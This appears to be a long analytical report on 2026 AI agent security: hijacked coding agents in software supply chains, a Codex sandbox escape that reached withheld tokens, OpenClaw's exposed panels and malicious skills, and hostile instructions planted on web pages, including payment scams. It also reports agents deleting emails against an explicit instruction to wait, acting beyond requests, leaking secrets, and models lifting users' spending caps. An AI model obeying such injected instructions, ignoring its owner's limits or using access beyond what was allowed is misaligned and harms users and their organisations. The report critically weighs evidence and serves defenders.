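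Some malicious packages spread themselves. On October 8, 2026, researchers found a malicious version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that it ran during installation, searched the machine for publishing tokens and tried to add itself to the victim's other packages. Tensorlake's isolation gave no protection because programmers install the package outside it. The package averaged about 12,000 downloads a week, but researchers detected the malicious version after about 11 minutes, while the malicious version of Cline stayed up for eight hours.

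Coding agents may make this problem worse because they also install packages, usually without anyone reviewing them. Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). The exact figure is uncertain because Bloom based it on a few dozen organisations and has security research to promote.

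The largest supply-chain attacks of 2026 seem to have begun in more familiar ways than a hijacked agent. In March, attackers compromised Axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Daniel Vaughan's *The Axios Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to a North Korean group and reports that the malicious code reached the system OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI replaced its signing certificate as a precaution, and no user data leaked. In November, an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials targeted more than 60,000 repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the malware ran in over 1,800 of them and sent their secrets to the attacker, which is far more damage than the Cline release did. Attackers can now also get into projects by hijacking agents, but stolen credentials remain a bigger problem.

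### A possible route into OpenAI's Codex

In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi described a similar route to OpenAI's Codex, which developers download from npm millions of times a month. They wrote in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) that they had been able to "gain control over the publishing pipeline". As at Cline, the route started with an agent that labelled issues from anyone.

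This agent ran in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections it can use. The researchers got Codex to run their commands, then read the memory of the program managing the job through a debugging channel that the sandbox had left open. There they found tokens that OpenAI's settings had kept from the agent. From there, they planned to alter the cache and eventually publish a malicious version of Codex.

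Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, gives a more cautious and better account of what the researchers proved. They ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment, but did not publish a malicious version of Codex. Their sandbox let the agent write files, while OpenAI's public settings allowed it only to read them. GitHub had restricted cache changes by untrusted jobs in June, so the later steps of the attack might also have failed. OpenAI changed the workflow in response to the report and paid an initial $1,000. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the official package, and the flaw has no CVE.

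### Repairs

The most effective fix is to deny secrets and powerful tools to any agent that reads outside text. Rizwan wrote that giving such an agent a command line amounts to giving one to every GitHub user. Cline removed its issue-sorting agents and decided that any replacement would have read-only access and no command line. OpenAI replaced its labelling agent with a single request to a model that has no tools for running commands. If the surrounding software accepts only labels from a fixed list, a successful injection can do little more than put the wrong label on an issue. However, a model without tools can't run the code to check whether a reported bug is real.

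Removing every secret is harder, because even a simple request to a model needs a key, but the surrounding software can hold that key where the model can't read it. RyotaK advised against letting strangers start Anthropic's GitHub tool at all. He had reported around 50 ways of getting past Claude Code's permission system, so he did not trust it to contain a hijacked agent. Sandboxes make an attack much harder, but the Copilot and Codex attacks suggest that secrets on the same machine may still be within reach.

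Projects also have to separate the job that reads issues from the job that publishes software. At Cline, the two jobs shared a cache. Cline has stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, which makes releases a little slower.

Short-lived credentials leave a thief little time to use them. Under npm's Trusted Publishing, maintainers tell npm which workflow may publish their package. GitHub gives that workflow a signed proof of identity, and npm exchanges the proof for a credential that expires within minutes. Cline has switched to this system. The thief in its case published the bad version two weeks after the last suspicious failure in the release workflow, by which time a short-lived credential would have expired. Plate added that maintainers should also turn off their older tokens, which a thief could still use.

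Trusted Publishing doesn't help if an attacker controls the approved workflow while it runs, which was the last stage of the plan against Codex. Bloom found that Trusted Publishing itself was also flawed, because npm identified a repository by name alone. An attacker could register a name that its owner had abandoned and publish the owner's package. This exposed more than 1,500 packages before GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix in October 2026. A signed record of where a package came from doesn't prove that the package is safe either. In August attackers published ten malicious versions of a package for generating code, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid records.

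Requiring a human to approve each release can also help, but only if a thief can't bypass the approval. Cline told Khan that its official releases already required a maintainer's approval. That rule applied to Cline's release process on GitHub, and the thief bypassed it by publishing the package directly to npm. Approval would have stopped the release only if npm had refused the package until a maintainer confirmed it.

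Anthropic recommends that a maintainer check an outsider's pull request earlier, before any workflow runs. This would stop an obvious attack like the one in Guan's pull request title. It is weaker against text that GitHub doesn't display, and maintainers would have to do some of the reading they had hoped to leave to the agent.

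## OpenClaw and adoption ahead of security practice

OpenClaw, the program that the intruder added to Cline's release, is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. In early 2026 it became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks, and researchers found serious security problems almost as quickly. The security company AISLE describes a gap between how much people trust such systems and how much scrutiny the systems have received. OpenClaw is a good test of that claim because outsiders can inspect its code and marketplace and detect many of the machines that run it.

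### What OpenClaw can reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Most early users knew it as Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw three days later.

OpenClaw's central part is the Gateway, a program on the user's machine that connects the chat apps, the language model and the tools. The model usually runs on another company's servers. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of the project's security problems, explains that the agent can read mail, use a browser, run commands, remember earlier conversations and work in the background all day. Enthusiasts called it "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

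An OpenClaw agent with access to email therefore has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and it can also delete files or install programs. According to OpenClaw's documentation in May 2026, the agent could by default run commands on its owner's computer without asking. A sandbox was available, but the owner had to turn it on. The defaults were stricter about who could talk to the agent. On most chat apps, a stranger who messaged it received a pairing code, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved the sender. The Gateway accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. By late November, OpenClaw's *Security* page described the defaults as "conservative", which is fair for access to the agent but not for what the agent may do.

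Steinberger warned that "most non-techies should not install this," as quoted by Enterprise Security Tech. By March 2 the project had 247,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, called it "the operating system for personal AI", according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). Steinberger had by then announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw.

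The rush has since slowed. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 16,832 changes to the code in May and 7,124 in June. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, with easier setup and sessions that several people can share. Stars and code changes don't show how many people use the agent, and nobody can count users directly because the agent runs on their own machines.

### Control panels open to the internet

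Owners manage OpenClaw through a control panel in the browser. Anyone who gets into the panel can read the owner's conversations, copy the stored keys to other services and run commands. Soon after the project became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln checked a few dozen panels by hand. Xakep reports that eight had no protection. On one of them, the owner had connected a Signal account and left the code for linking new devices visible, so a visitor with a phone could have taken over the account.

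The cause was that OpenClaw, by design, automatically trusted connections from the computer it ran on. Some owners had put it behind a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on. If they set up the proxy wrongly, every visitor appeared to be connecting from that same computer.

Companies that scan the internet soon published much larger numbers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked growth from around 1,000 installations to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. SecurityScorecard found panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Admin By Request reports that it later raised its figure to more than 135,000 installations. At the RSAC security conference that spring, Etay Maor of Cato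 Networks searched Censys's data during an interview and got "almost half a million", Claw Times reports. But CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, confirmed only 63,070 using Censys data for March 31.

The last two figures differ almost eightfold although both came from Censys, so the searches probably counted different things. Penligent, a security company, lists several ways researchers define "exposed". A count may include every address that hosts a panel, every machine that resembles OpenClaw in some detail, or only panels without a strong login. The figure of 63,070 seems the best estimate for that date, because it includes only systems that both matched the software and gave a live response. Claw Times is a weak, second-hand source for the half million.

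None of these totals measures how many panels were unprotected. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* nevertheless describes more than 30,000 installations with "no authentication at all", apparently based on a scan that showed only that they were reachable. O'Reilly's check comes closer, but his sample was tiny. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of its first 28,663 addresses, about 45%, as vulnerable to an outsider running commands. That share is worrying, but it doesn't show that anyone broke in.

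The maintainers have fixed most of this vulnerability. By May, the Gateway refused connections unless the owner had set up a login, and it no longer treated forwarded visitors as local. Version 2.0 also blocks any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). But the ready-made server container images still listen to the network by default, so their owners have to make sure a login is in place.

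CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell sharply after February and attributes this partly to public warnings. A fall is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the usual figure for the February peak, 135,000, comes from SecurityScorecard and the March figure comes from another company's scan.

### Malicious skills in the marketplace

OpenClaw's add-ons, called *skills*, are folders of plain-language instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. Users share them through a public registry called ClawHub. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that when someone uses a skill, OpenClaw copies its instructions into the context window before the conversation begins, on the assumption that the owner wanted them there. The installer did not check a signature or anything else that would reveal tampering. An attacker can put commands in a skill and rely on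 the user to install them, instead of emailing the agent and hoping it treats the email as a command.

Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, according to Immersive Labs (2026). Attackers began doing so within days of the project's rise, and many targeted users rather than the model. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading bots or social media tools and used convincing documentation to trick users into downloading malware. On Macs, some of this malware collected browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

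The number of malicious skills depends on the date and on who was counting:

- Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported at least 14 uploads between January 27 and 29.
- Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills on February 1 and judged 341 malicious, or 12%. It linked 335 of them to one campaign, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*.
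- Koi later raised its total to 824, by which time ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. That is about 8%.
- Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, counted 1,184.
- The security company Snyk scanned about 4,000 skills and found outright malicious payloads in 76, or 2%. It found another problem in 283, which exposed passwords or keys.

Immersive Labs lists the Koi, Antiy and Snyk figures together. TechBullion's claim that Koi's 824 skills made up about 20% of the registry does not fit the registry's size at the time. *OpenClaw Security Risks* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives "one in twelve", which does fit. However, a single user published more than 314 malicious skills, so the share mostly reflects a few people uploading in bulk. It is weak evidence of how likely a typical user was to install one, and none of these counts includes victims.

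In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a large malware-scanning service, would check every skill. VirusTotal compares the skill with known malware, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts to determine what they do. OpenClaw approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks the download if it is malicious. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill changes. The maintainers admitted this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary English may not resemble any known virus.

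Xiong and Zhang later tested how well the scanning worked. ClawHub had grown from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, and by then showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a language model, and a *static analysis* tool, which searches files for suspicious patterns without running them. All three had produced verdicts on 61,990 skills, and the verdicts differed for 23,702 of them. Two reviewers with experience in software security then examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts and discussed the cases where their own judgments differed.

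The language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, VirusTotal 25%, and the static analysis tool 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would still have flagged about 24%. These results are less alarming than they look because the reviewers flagged anything that deserved human attention, a much broader category than malware. VirusTotal scored low partly because it looks for something narrower. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry. The results still support the maintainers' warning that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

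User reviews have not filled the gap. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars and no comments. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85% referred to at least one sensitive ability, most often running commands or using the network. Useful skills need those abilities, so referring to them is not a sign of bad intent, but very few people have publicly vouched for software that can do a lot. Outside review also became harder during the study, when the public archive of skill files went offline and the registry stopped showing the text of comments.

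### Faults in the software itself

Attackers could exploit some of OpenClaw's flaws without deceiving a model. Adversa AI, a security company, describes one, CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8. The control panel trusted a Gateway address supplied in a link. If the owner clicked a malicious link, the attacker could obtain the token that controlled the agent and then run commands on the owner's computer. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

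Attackers could exploit another flaw, ClawJacked, just by getting a user to visit a hostile website. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* explains that a script on the site could connect to the Gateway on the visitor's own computer and guess passwords until one worked. Restricting the Gateway to local connections did not prevent this, because the connection came from the visitor's browser on the same computer. The maintainers released a fix within 24 hours of the report.

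OpenClaw's developers had patched more than 60 vulnerabilities by mid-February, according to BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw*. The large number is unsurprising, since Steinberger had built the program in a few weeks by having AI write much of the code, with little testing. It also reflects how many researchers were looking for flaws. AISLE announced in a post that it had become the top source of OpenClaw disclosures, which suggests that the project had enough users to make that distinction worth having.

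In September, the project announced the results of a fuller check, an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The maintainers had fixed everything that needed action. One recurring fault was that limits on a request got lost when the agent split the work into several steps. Another was that a long-running task could keep its access after the owner had withdrawn it. The audit was part of a programme that Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes as a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI employs Steinberger, though this gives little reason to doubt the findings.

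The maintainers' response was fast compared with Microsoft's response to EchoLeak, but each OpenClaw owner has to install the update. Claw Times notes that the project has no central way to patch or switch off installations. An owner who doesn't keep up with updates can remain exposed for months, even when a fix is ready in a day.

### Instructions hidden in messages

OpenClaw is also vulnerable to ordinary indirect prompt injection. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, the researcher Matvey Kukuy sent an OpenClaw agent an email containing malicious instructions, and the agent acted on them immediately. This single demonstration from early 2026 shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work or whether it would still work with a current model.

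The pairing code keeps strangers from talking to the agent, but a stranger's email or web page still reaches the model whenever the owner asks the agent to read it. OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges this and describes prompt injection as "not solved". The software puts markers around outside text and removes character sequences that could pass for the start of a new speaker's turn. The documentation also recommends using the strongest available model and having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass on a summary. That agent has no tools to act on a hostile email, although its summary might still carry the attacker's instruction to an agent that does.

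The project usually closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or some other enforced limit. There is a practical case for this, since the maintainers already know that models can be fooled and more examples would not help them fix it. But by default the agent can run commands without approval and the sandbox is off, so a successful injection often has no further limit to get past. The most damaging outcome can then count as expected behaviour, and the project's vulnerability count leaves out much of the risk from injection.

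### Warnings, bans and continued interest

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Officials were divided, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that thousands of people had attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission, and several local governments announced support for companies building on the software.

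Microsoft's position changed too. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own desktop product based on OpenClaw. TechBullion reports that Meta banned OpenClaw from work devices and warned staff that they could lose their jobs for installing it. The article cites no document and also promotes a paid OpenClaw hosting service, so the claim about Meta needs better support.

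O'Reilly, who had found the open panels, became the project's lead security adviser. He told Infosecurity Magazine that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his own business.

### Damage without an attacker

Agents with broad access can also do harm when nobody is trying to hijack them. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to wait for confirmation before acting on her inbox, but it deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, as TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* recounts. Her instruction relied on the model to follow it, but a rule in the mail software requiring approval for each deletion would have worked regardless. In another case, a student discovered that his agent had made him a dating profile and was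 screening matches, which he had not directly asked it to do.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a quieter example, which came to light in November 2026. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords and logins for two other internal systems. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside company that ran the model. In a fresh copy of the project without the file, it collected all the settings stored in the computer's environment, which exposed more passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

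The passwords went to an AI provider, and there are no reports that a thief obtained them. The company still had to treat them as exposed, because copies now existed in places it did not control. The case comes from NordLayer, which sells network security and found the leak with its own monitoring product. It is an anecdote from an interested party and does not show how common such leaks are. The account is believable because a model can use only what it reads, and whoever set up the project had put four systems' secrets in a file that the assistant needed for one of them. Keeping the token in its own file would have prevented the original leak, but a prompt injection filter would not have, because there was no injection.

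### How far security lagged behind

OpenClaw's security measures lagged behind its adoption. The software spread in the last week of January, and malicious skills appeared the same week. Marketplace scanning began in February, when hundreds of malicious skills were already there. The installer that refuses to put an unprotected agent on a network came out at the end of August, and the results of the outside audit followed in September. By then most of the growth was over. Of the skills visible in June, 63% had appeared in March and April.

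Adoption of OpenClaw outran its security. Maintainers fixed known bugs quickly, but safe installation, review of add-ons, and limits on what the agent could do lagged behind. Those limits have changed least, and version 2.0 still does not turn on the sandbox automatically.

OpenClaw may be an extreme case. One person wrote it quickly, gave it away and told most people not to install it. A bank that buys an agent from a large supplier will probably check it more carefully. But Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that OpenClaw adds no new category of risk and only amplifies the risks that all agents share. The cases of Copilot, Comet and Cline support that view. Large or well-funded companies made those products, and attackers or researchers still exploited the same combination of outside text and broad access.

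### Why the gap persists

An agent becomes more useful as its owner gives it more access to their accounts. One with read-only access to a calendar can point out a clash between two meetings, while one with full access can also move a meeting and write to the other guests. The owner benefits immediately, while any harm comes only if something goes wrong. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted this trade-off openly, and their documentation describes running commands without approval as an intentional choice for the user's convenience.

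Employees also install agents without asking. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* observes that OpenClaw tends to be installed outside a company's normal channels for distributing software. CrowdStrike sells tools for finding it, but *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (Ullrich, 2026) recommended free scripts for the same purpose in February, which suggests that the need was real. A security team can't update or restrict a program it doesn't know about. Version 2.0 makes informal installation even easier, because its setup looks for AI accounts and keys already on the machine and offers to use them.

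The hardest problem is identity. Most personal agents have no account of their own and work through their owner's logins, so email services and file stores treat the agent as the owner. The service can't give the agent fewer rights than the owner has, and its records may not show which of them deleted a file. An owner who wants to cut off the agent has to find and cancel each login it uses. An agent that several people can message also becomes a confused deputy, using its permissions on behalf of people who may not have them. OpenClaw's documentation warns that each of those people can steer everything the agent has permission to do.

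SecurityScorecard recommends treating an agent as a separate identity, with the restricted access a company would give a new employee. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described the problem as one of privileged access. This view is right, but staff can undo the restriction. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's official connection blocked an AI assistant from the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether a personal access token would get around this. The assistant confirmed that it would, and the employee's own permissions replaced the limits the company had set.

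### Official advice and whether people follow it

In 2026, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from other countries issued joint guidance that classed autonomous agent frameworks as critical routes of attack, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

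OpenClaw advises companies to run the agent on a dedicated machine, with a separate user account and browser profile, and to keep personal accounts off that machine. Its documentation includes a ready-made strict configuration that blocks commands and file access. This makes the agent much safer but leaves it able to do little beyond exchanging messages. OpenClaw suggests turning tools back on one at a time for agents the owner trusts.

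There is little evidence that people follow such advice. The fall in exposed panels suggests that some owners responded to warnings, but part of it may be due to safer defaults, which also protect people who never read the guidance. Outside scans can't show how many owners have turned on the sandbox or given their agent separate accounts. ClawHub, a marketplace where safety depends on users inspecting what they install, kept growing despite the warnings, and most of its skills had no public feedback.

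## Malicious instructions found on public web pages

In most demonstrations against browser agents and OpenClaw, researchers planted the hostile text themselves. In 2026 several security teams searched the web for instructions that other people had planted, and found thousands. Most were jokes, advertising or meant to keep AI systems away, and a few were attempts at theft or destruction.

A find like this can mean four quite different things:

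1. The text exists on a page.
2. An agent read it.
3. The agent obeyed it.
4. Someone lost money, data or access as a result.

A web crawl can establish only that malicious instructions exist on a page. Researchers need an agent's own records to show that it read and obeyed them, and they need to find a victim or trace a payment to show a loss. They can also test their own agent on a real page, which shows that an agent can obey the instructions but not that anyone's agent has done so in ordinary use.

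### Google's search of a web archive

In its study, published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, so it has little from Facebook, X or LinkedIn. Google knew that people had seen injections on social media but left those for a later study.

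Google first searched for phrases that often appear in injections. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by its purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Even a real instruction to AI agents can be benign. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a notice telling agents not to follow the examples below it.

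The injections that remained ranged from pranks to vandalism. Some site owners wanted AI systems to change their tone, add context to a summary or recommend a business. Others wanted to keep AI systems out, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were written to obtain private data, but the example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Several pages contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

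All of this evidence shows only that malicious instructions appear on web pages. AI News (2026) reported that public pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google, but Google's post does not describe any hijacked agent.

### What a 32% rise can hide

Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the count could have gone from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, or whether it was counting pages or whole websites. If it counted pages, a single site owner could have added hundreds to the total in an afternoon by putting the same sentence on each one.

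In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common these injections are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The true number of injections is higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording, most languages other than English, and text inside images.

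The researchers found more injections through Censys and a similar scanning service, Shodan, bringing the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were attempts to obtain private information, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's own instructions. Another 157 contained harmful commands, such as one to delete a database. If Google's malicious category also contained about 170 injections, a 32% rise would mean about 54 more among billions of pages. This is only an illustration, because the two teams used different data and methods. But one of the common texts appeared on 548 pages of a single host, so one person could cause a larger change. Google's view that interest is growing is plausible, but the percentage is weak evidence for it.

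Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had planted 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, while only 2% came from visitors' comments. The Reddit comment that Brave used against Comet is therefore not typical of the injections now on the web. The most common injection was a request for random numbers, presumably meant to spoil the data of companies that copy websites in bulk. Injections were also rarer on the most popular sites, so an agent on an everyday errand is less likely to encounter one.

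Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), including six in which the model recognised it as an injection. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, because removing the page's code also removed the clues that the text was hidden.

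The models in these laboratory tests obeyed real injections, but they had no tools, so they could not have sent money or deleted anything. The overall rate also looks a little better than it should, because some models failed to produce a usable summary when given a page's full code.

### Forcepoint's ten examples

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings on April 22, the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the company found by searching for similar phrases.

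| Aim | What the pages contained |
|---|---|
| Prank or test | One hidden text that may be a probe for vulnerable AI systems |
| Search manipulation | One instruction to send readers to the site; another to credit its author, suggest hiring him and repeat the word "cows" |
| Blocking AI readers | One copyright notice with a request for a poem about corn; one string meant to make Anthropic's models refuse |
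| Theft of keys | One request for a secret key |
| Reaching restricted pages | One instruction to open an administration page |
| Deletion | One command to delete what looks like a backup folder |
| Payment fraud | One request to send $5,000 through PayPal; one link to a donation page |

Sewani treats nearly all of these as attacks, but several have more innocent explanations. The page with the request for a key also contained an instruction to AI systems not to reveal "the flag", hackers' term for the answer to a practice puzzle. Its author may have been trying to catch people who let an AI solve the puzzle for them. The instruction to open an administration page could also be a trap. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections designed to expose bots by getting them to do something a human visitor would not. Sewani calls the copyright notice deceptive, but a site's owner usually holds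 the copyright in its text.

The $5,000 request is harder to excuse. Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show that someone meant it for immediate use. That may be right, but $5,000 is an odd amount to request if the thief hopes to go unnoticed.

Sewani's ten examples show only that the instructions were on the pages, but Sewani concludes that in every case an agent takes in the page and "a real-world action executes". Sewani also suggests that shared wording across sites points to organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two companies' findings and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Copying is a simpler explanation of the shared wording. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, and many of the most common templates were requests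 for nonsense or a story, which people can easily copy from one another.

### Pages that ask an agent to pay

The clearest examples of criminal intent are two scams described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report that the security company Zscaler published in July 2026.

The first was a website posing as documentation for a Python programming library. Its makers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding error might find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that fixing the error required a $3 developer licence and gave a link for paying by card. The page could also start a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet and then display a fake licence key. Ten GitHub repositories led to similar sites. Human visitors also saw a request for payment, so the scam did not depend on agents.

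Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and pointed it at the page, with no real money at risk. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", but it had measured only whether agents obeyed in a test.

Anyone can inspect the wallet's payments on the Ethereum network, which gives a rare chance to look for actual victims. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects those payments came from earlier scams. There is no sign that an agent paid the requested sum in ether, though card payments would not appear in the wallet's records.

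As the finding spread, the test came to be reported as an actual theft. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the two scams as "resulting in financial losses", although Zscaler reported none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* was more careful and reported that attackers had begun embedding instructions in websites.

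The second scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text contained instructions for AI systems to present the fake site as the official one, so an agent might recommend it to a user. No model accepted the fake site as genuine when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

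Unit 42 had found another scam in December 2025, on a page advertising "military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Its author had labelled the hiding methods in the page's code, which suggests someone was testing which would work. The page is good evidence of what a scammer wanted, but Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in real use.

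### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. It drew on research that the email security company Proofpoint published in July.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Sellers advertise them on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One sample email had white text on a white background. A sample PDF looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read that instruction, given its position in the file. Sellers also planned to hide instructions in image descriptions in online advertisements, which would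 let them reach agents through websites they did not control.

The advertisements show that people are building these tools and offering them for sale, but not that anyone has bought one or used it successfully. Proofpoint itself calls the methods experimental. It says criminals have been slow to change because tricking people still works well, which is a sensible explanation. It expects more attacks on AI systems as these systems become more common. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, but its account is more credible because it admits that most reporting so far comes from research, not real attacks.

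### The search for victims

None of these sources reports a confirmed victim of an injection on an ordinary web page. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), from another security company, put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection in general at a handful in May.

The closest case is the theft from Cline, which very probably began with a malicious issue on GitHub, itself a public web page. But the thief aimed that text at one particular agent, whereas the pages that Google and Forcepoint found can take effect only if a suitable agent happens to visit them.

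According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud promised in December to stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had used to counter abuse. This doesn't establish that any agent handed over the information.

Theft through an agent is possible. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. A cap offers little protection if the agent can raise it. These were also tests, and no one stole the money.

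Some victims may never find out about the attack, because the instructions are usually hidden and the agent acts through the user's own accounts. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that scammers may ask for $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. A programmer who notices a $3 charge for a software licence may assume it is genuine.

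The evidence can also disappear. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements were gone. A site can show hostile text only to AI agents and a normal page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The companies that run agents have the best records because they can see both the page and the tool calls that followed, but they have little to gain from disclosing that an agent was used to steal from a customer.

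So small thefts may well have gone unnoticed. Large-scale theft is less likely, because thousands of customers would have disputed charges or complained, as Instagram users did within weeks. Agent developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how often their agents encounter hostile instructions on the web and how often they follow them.

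## Security reports that claimed more than their evidence

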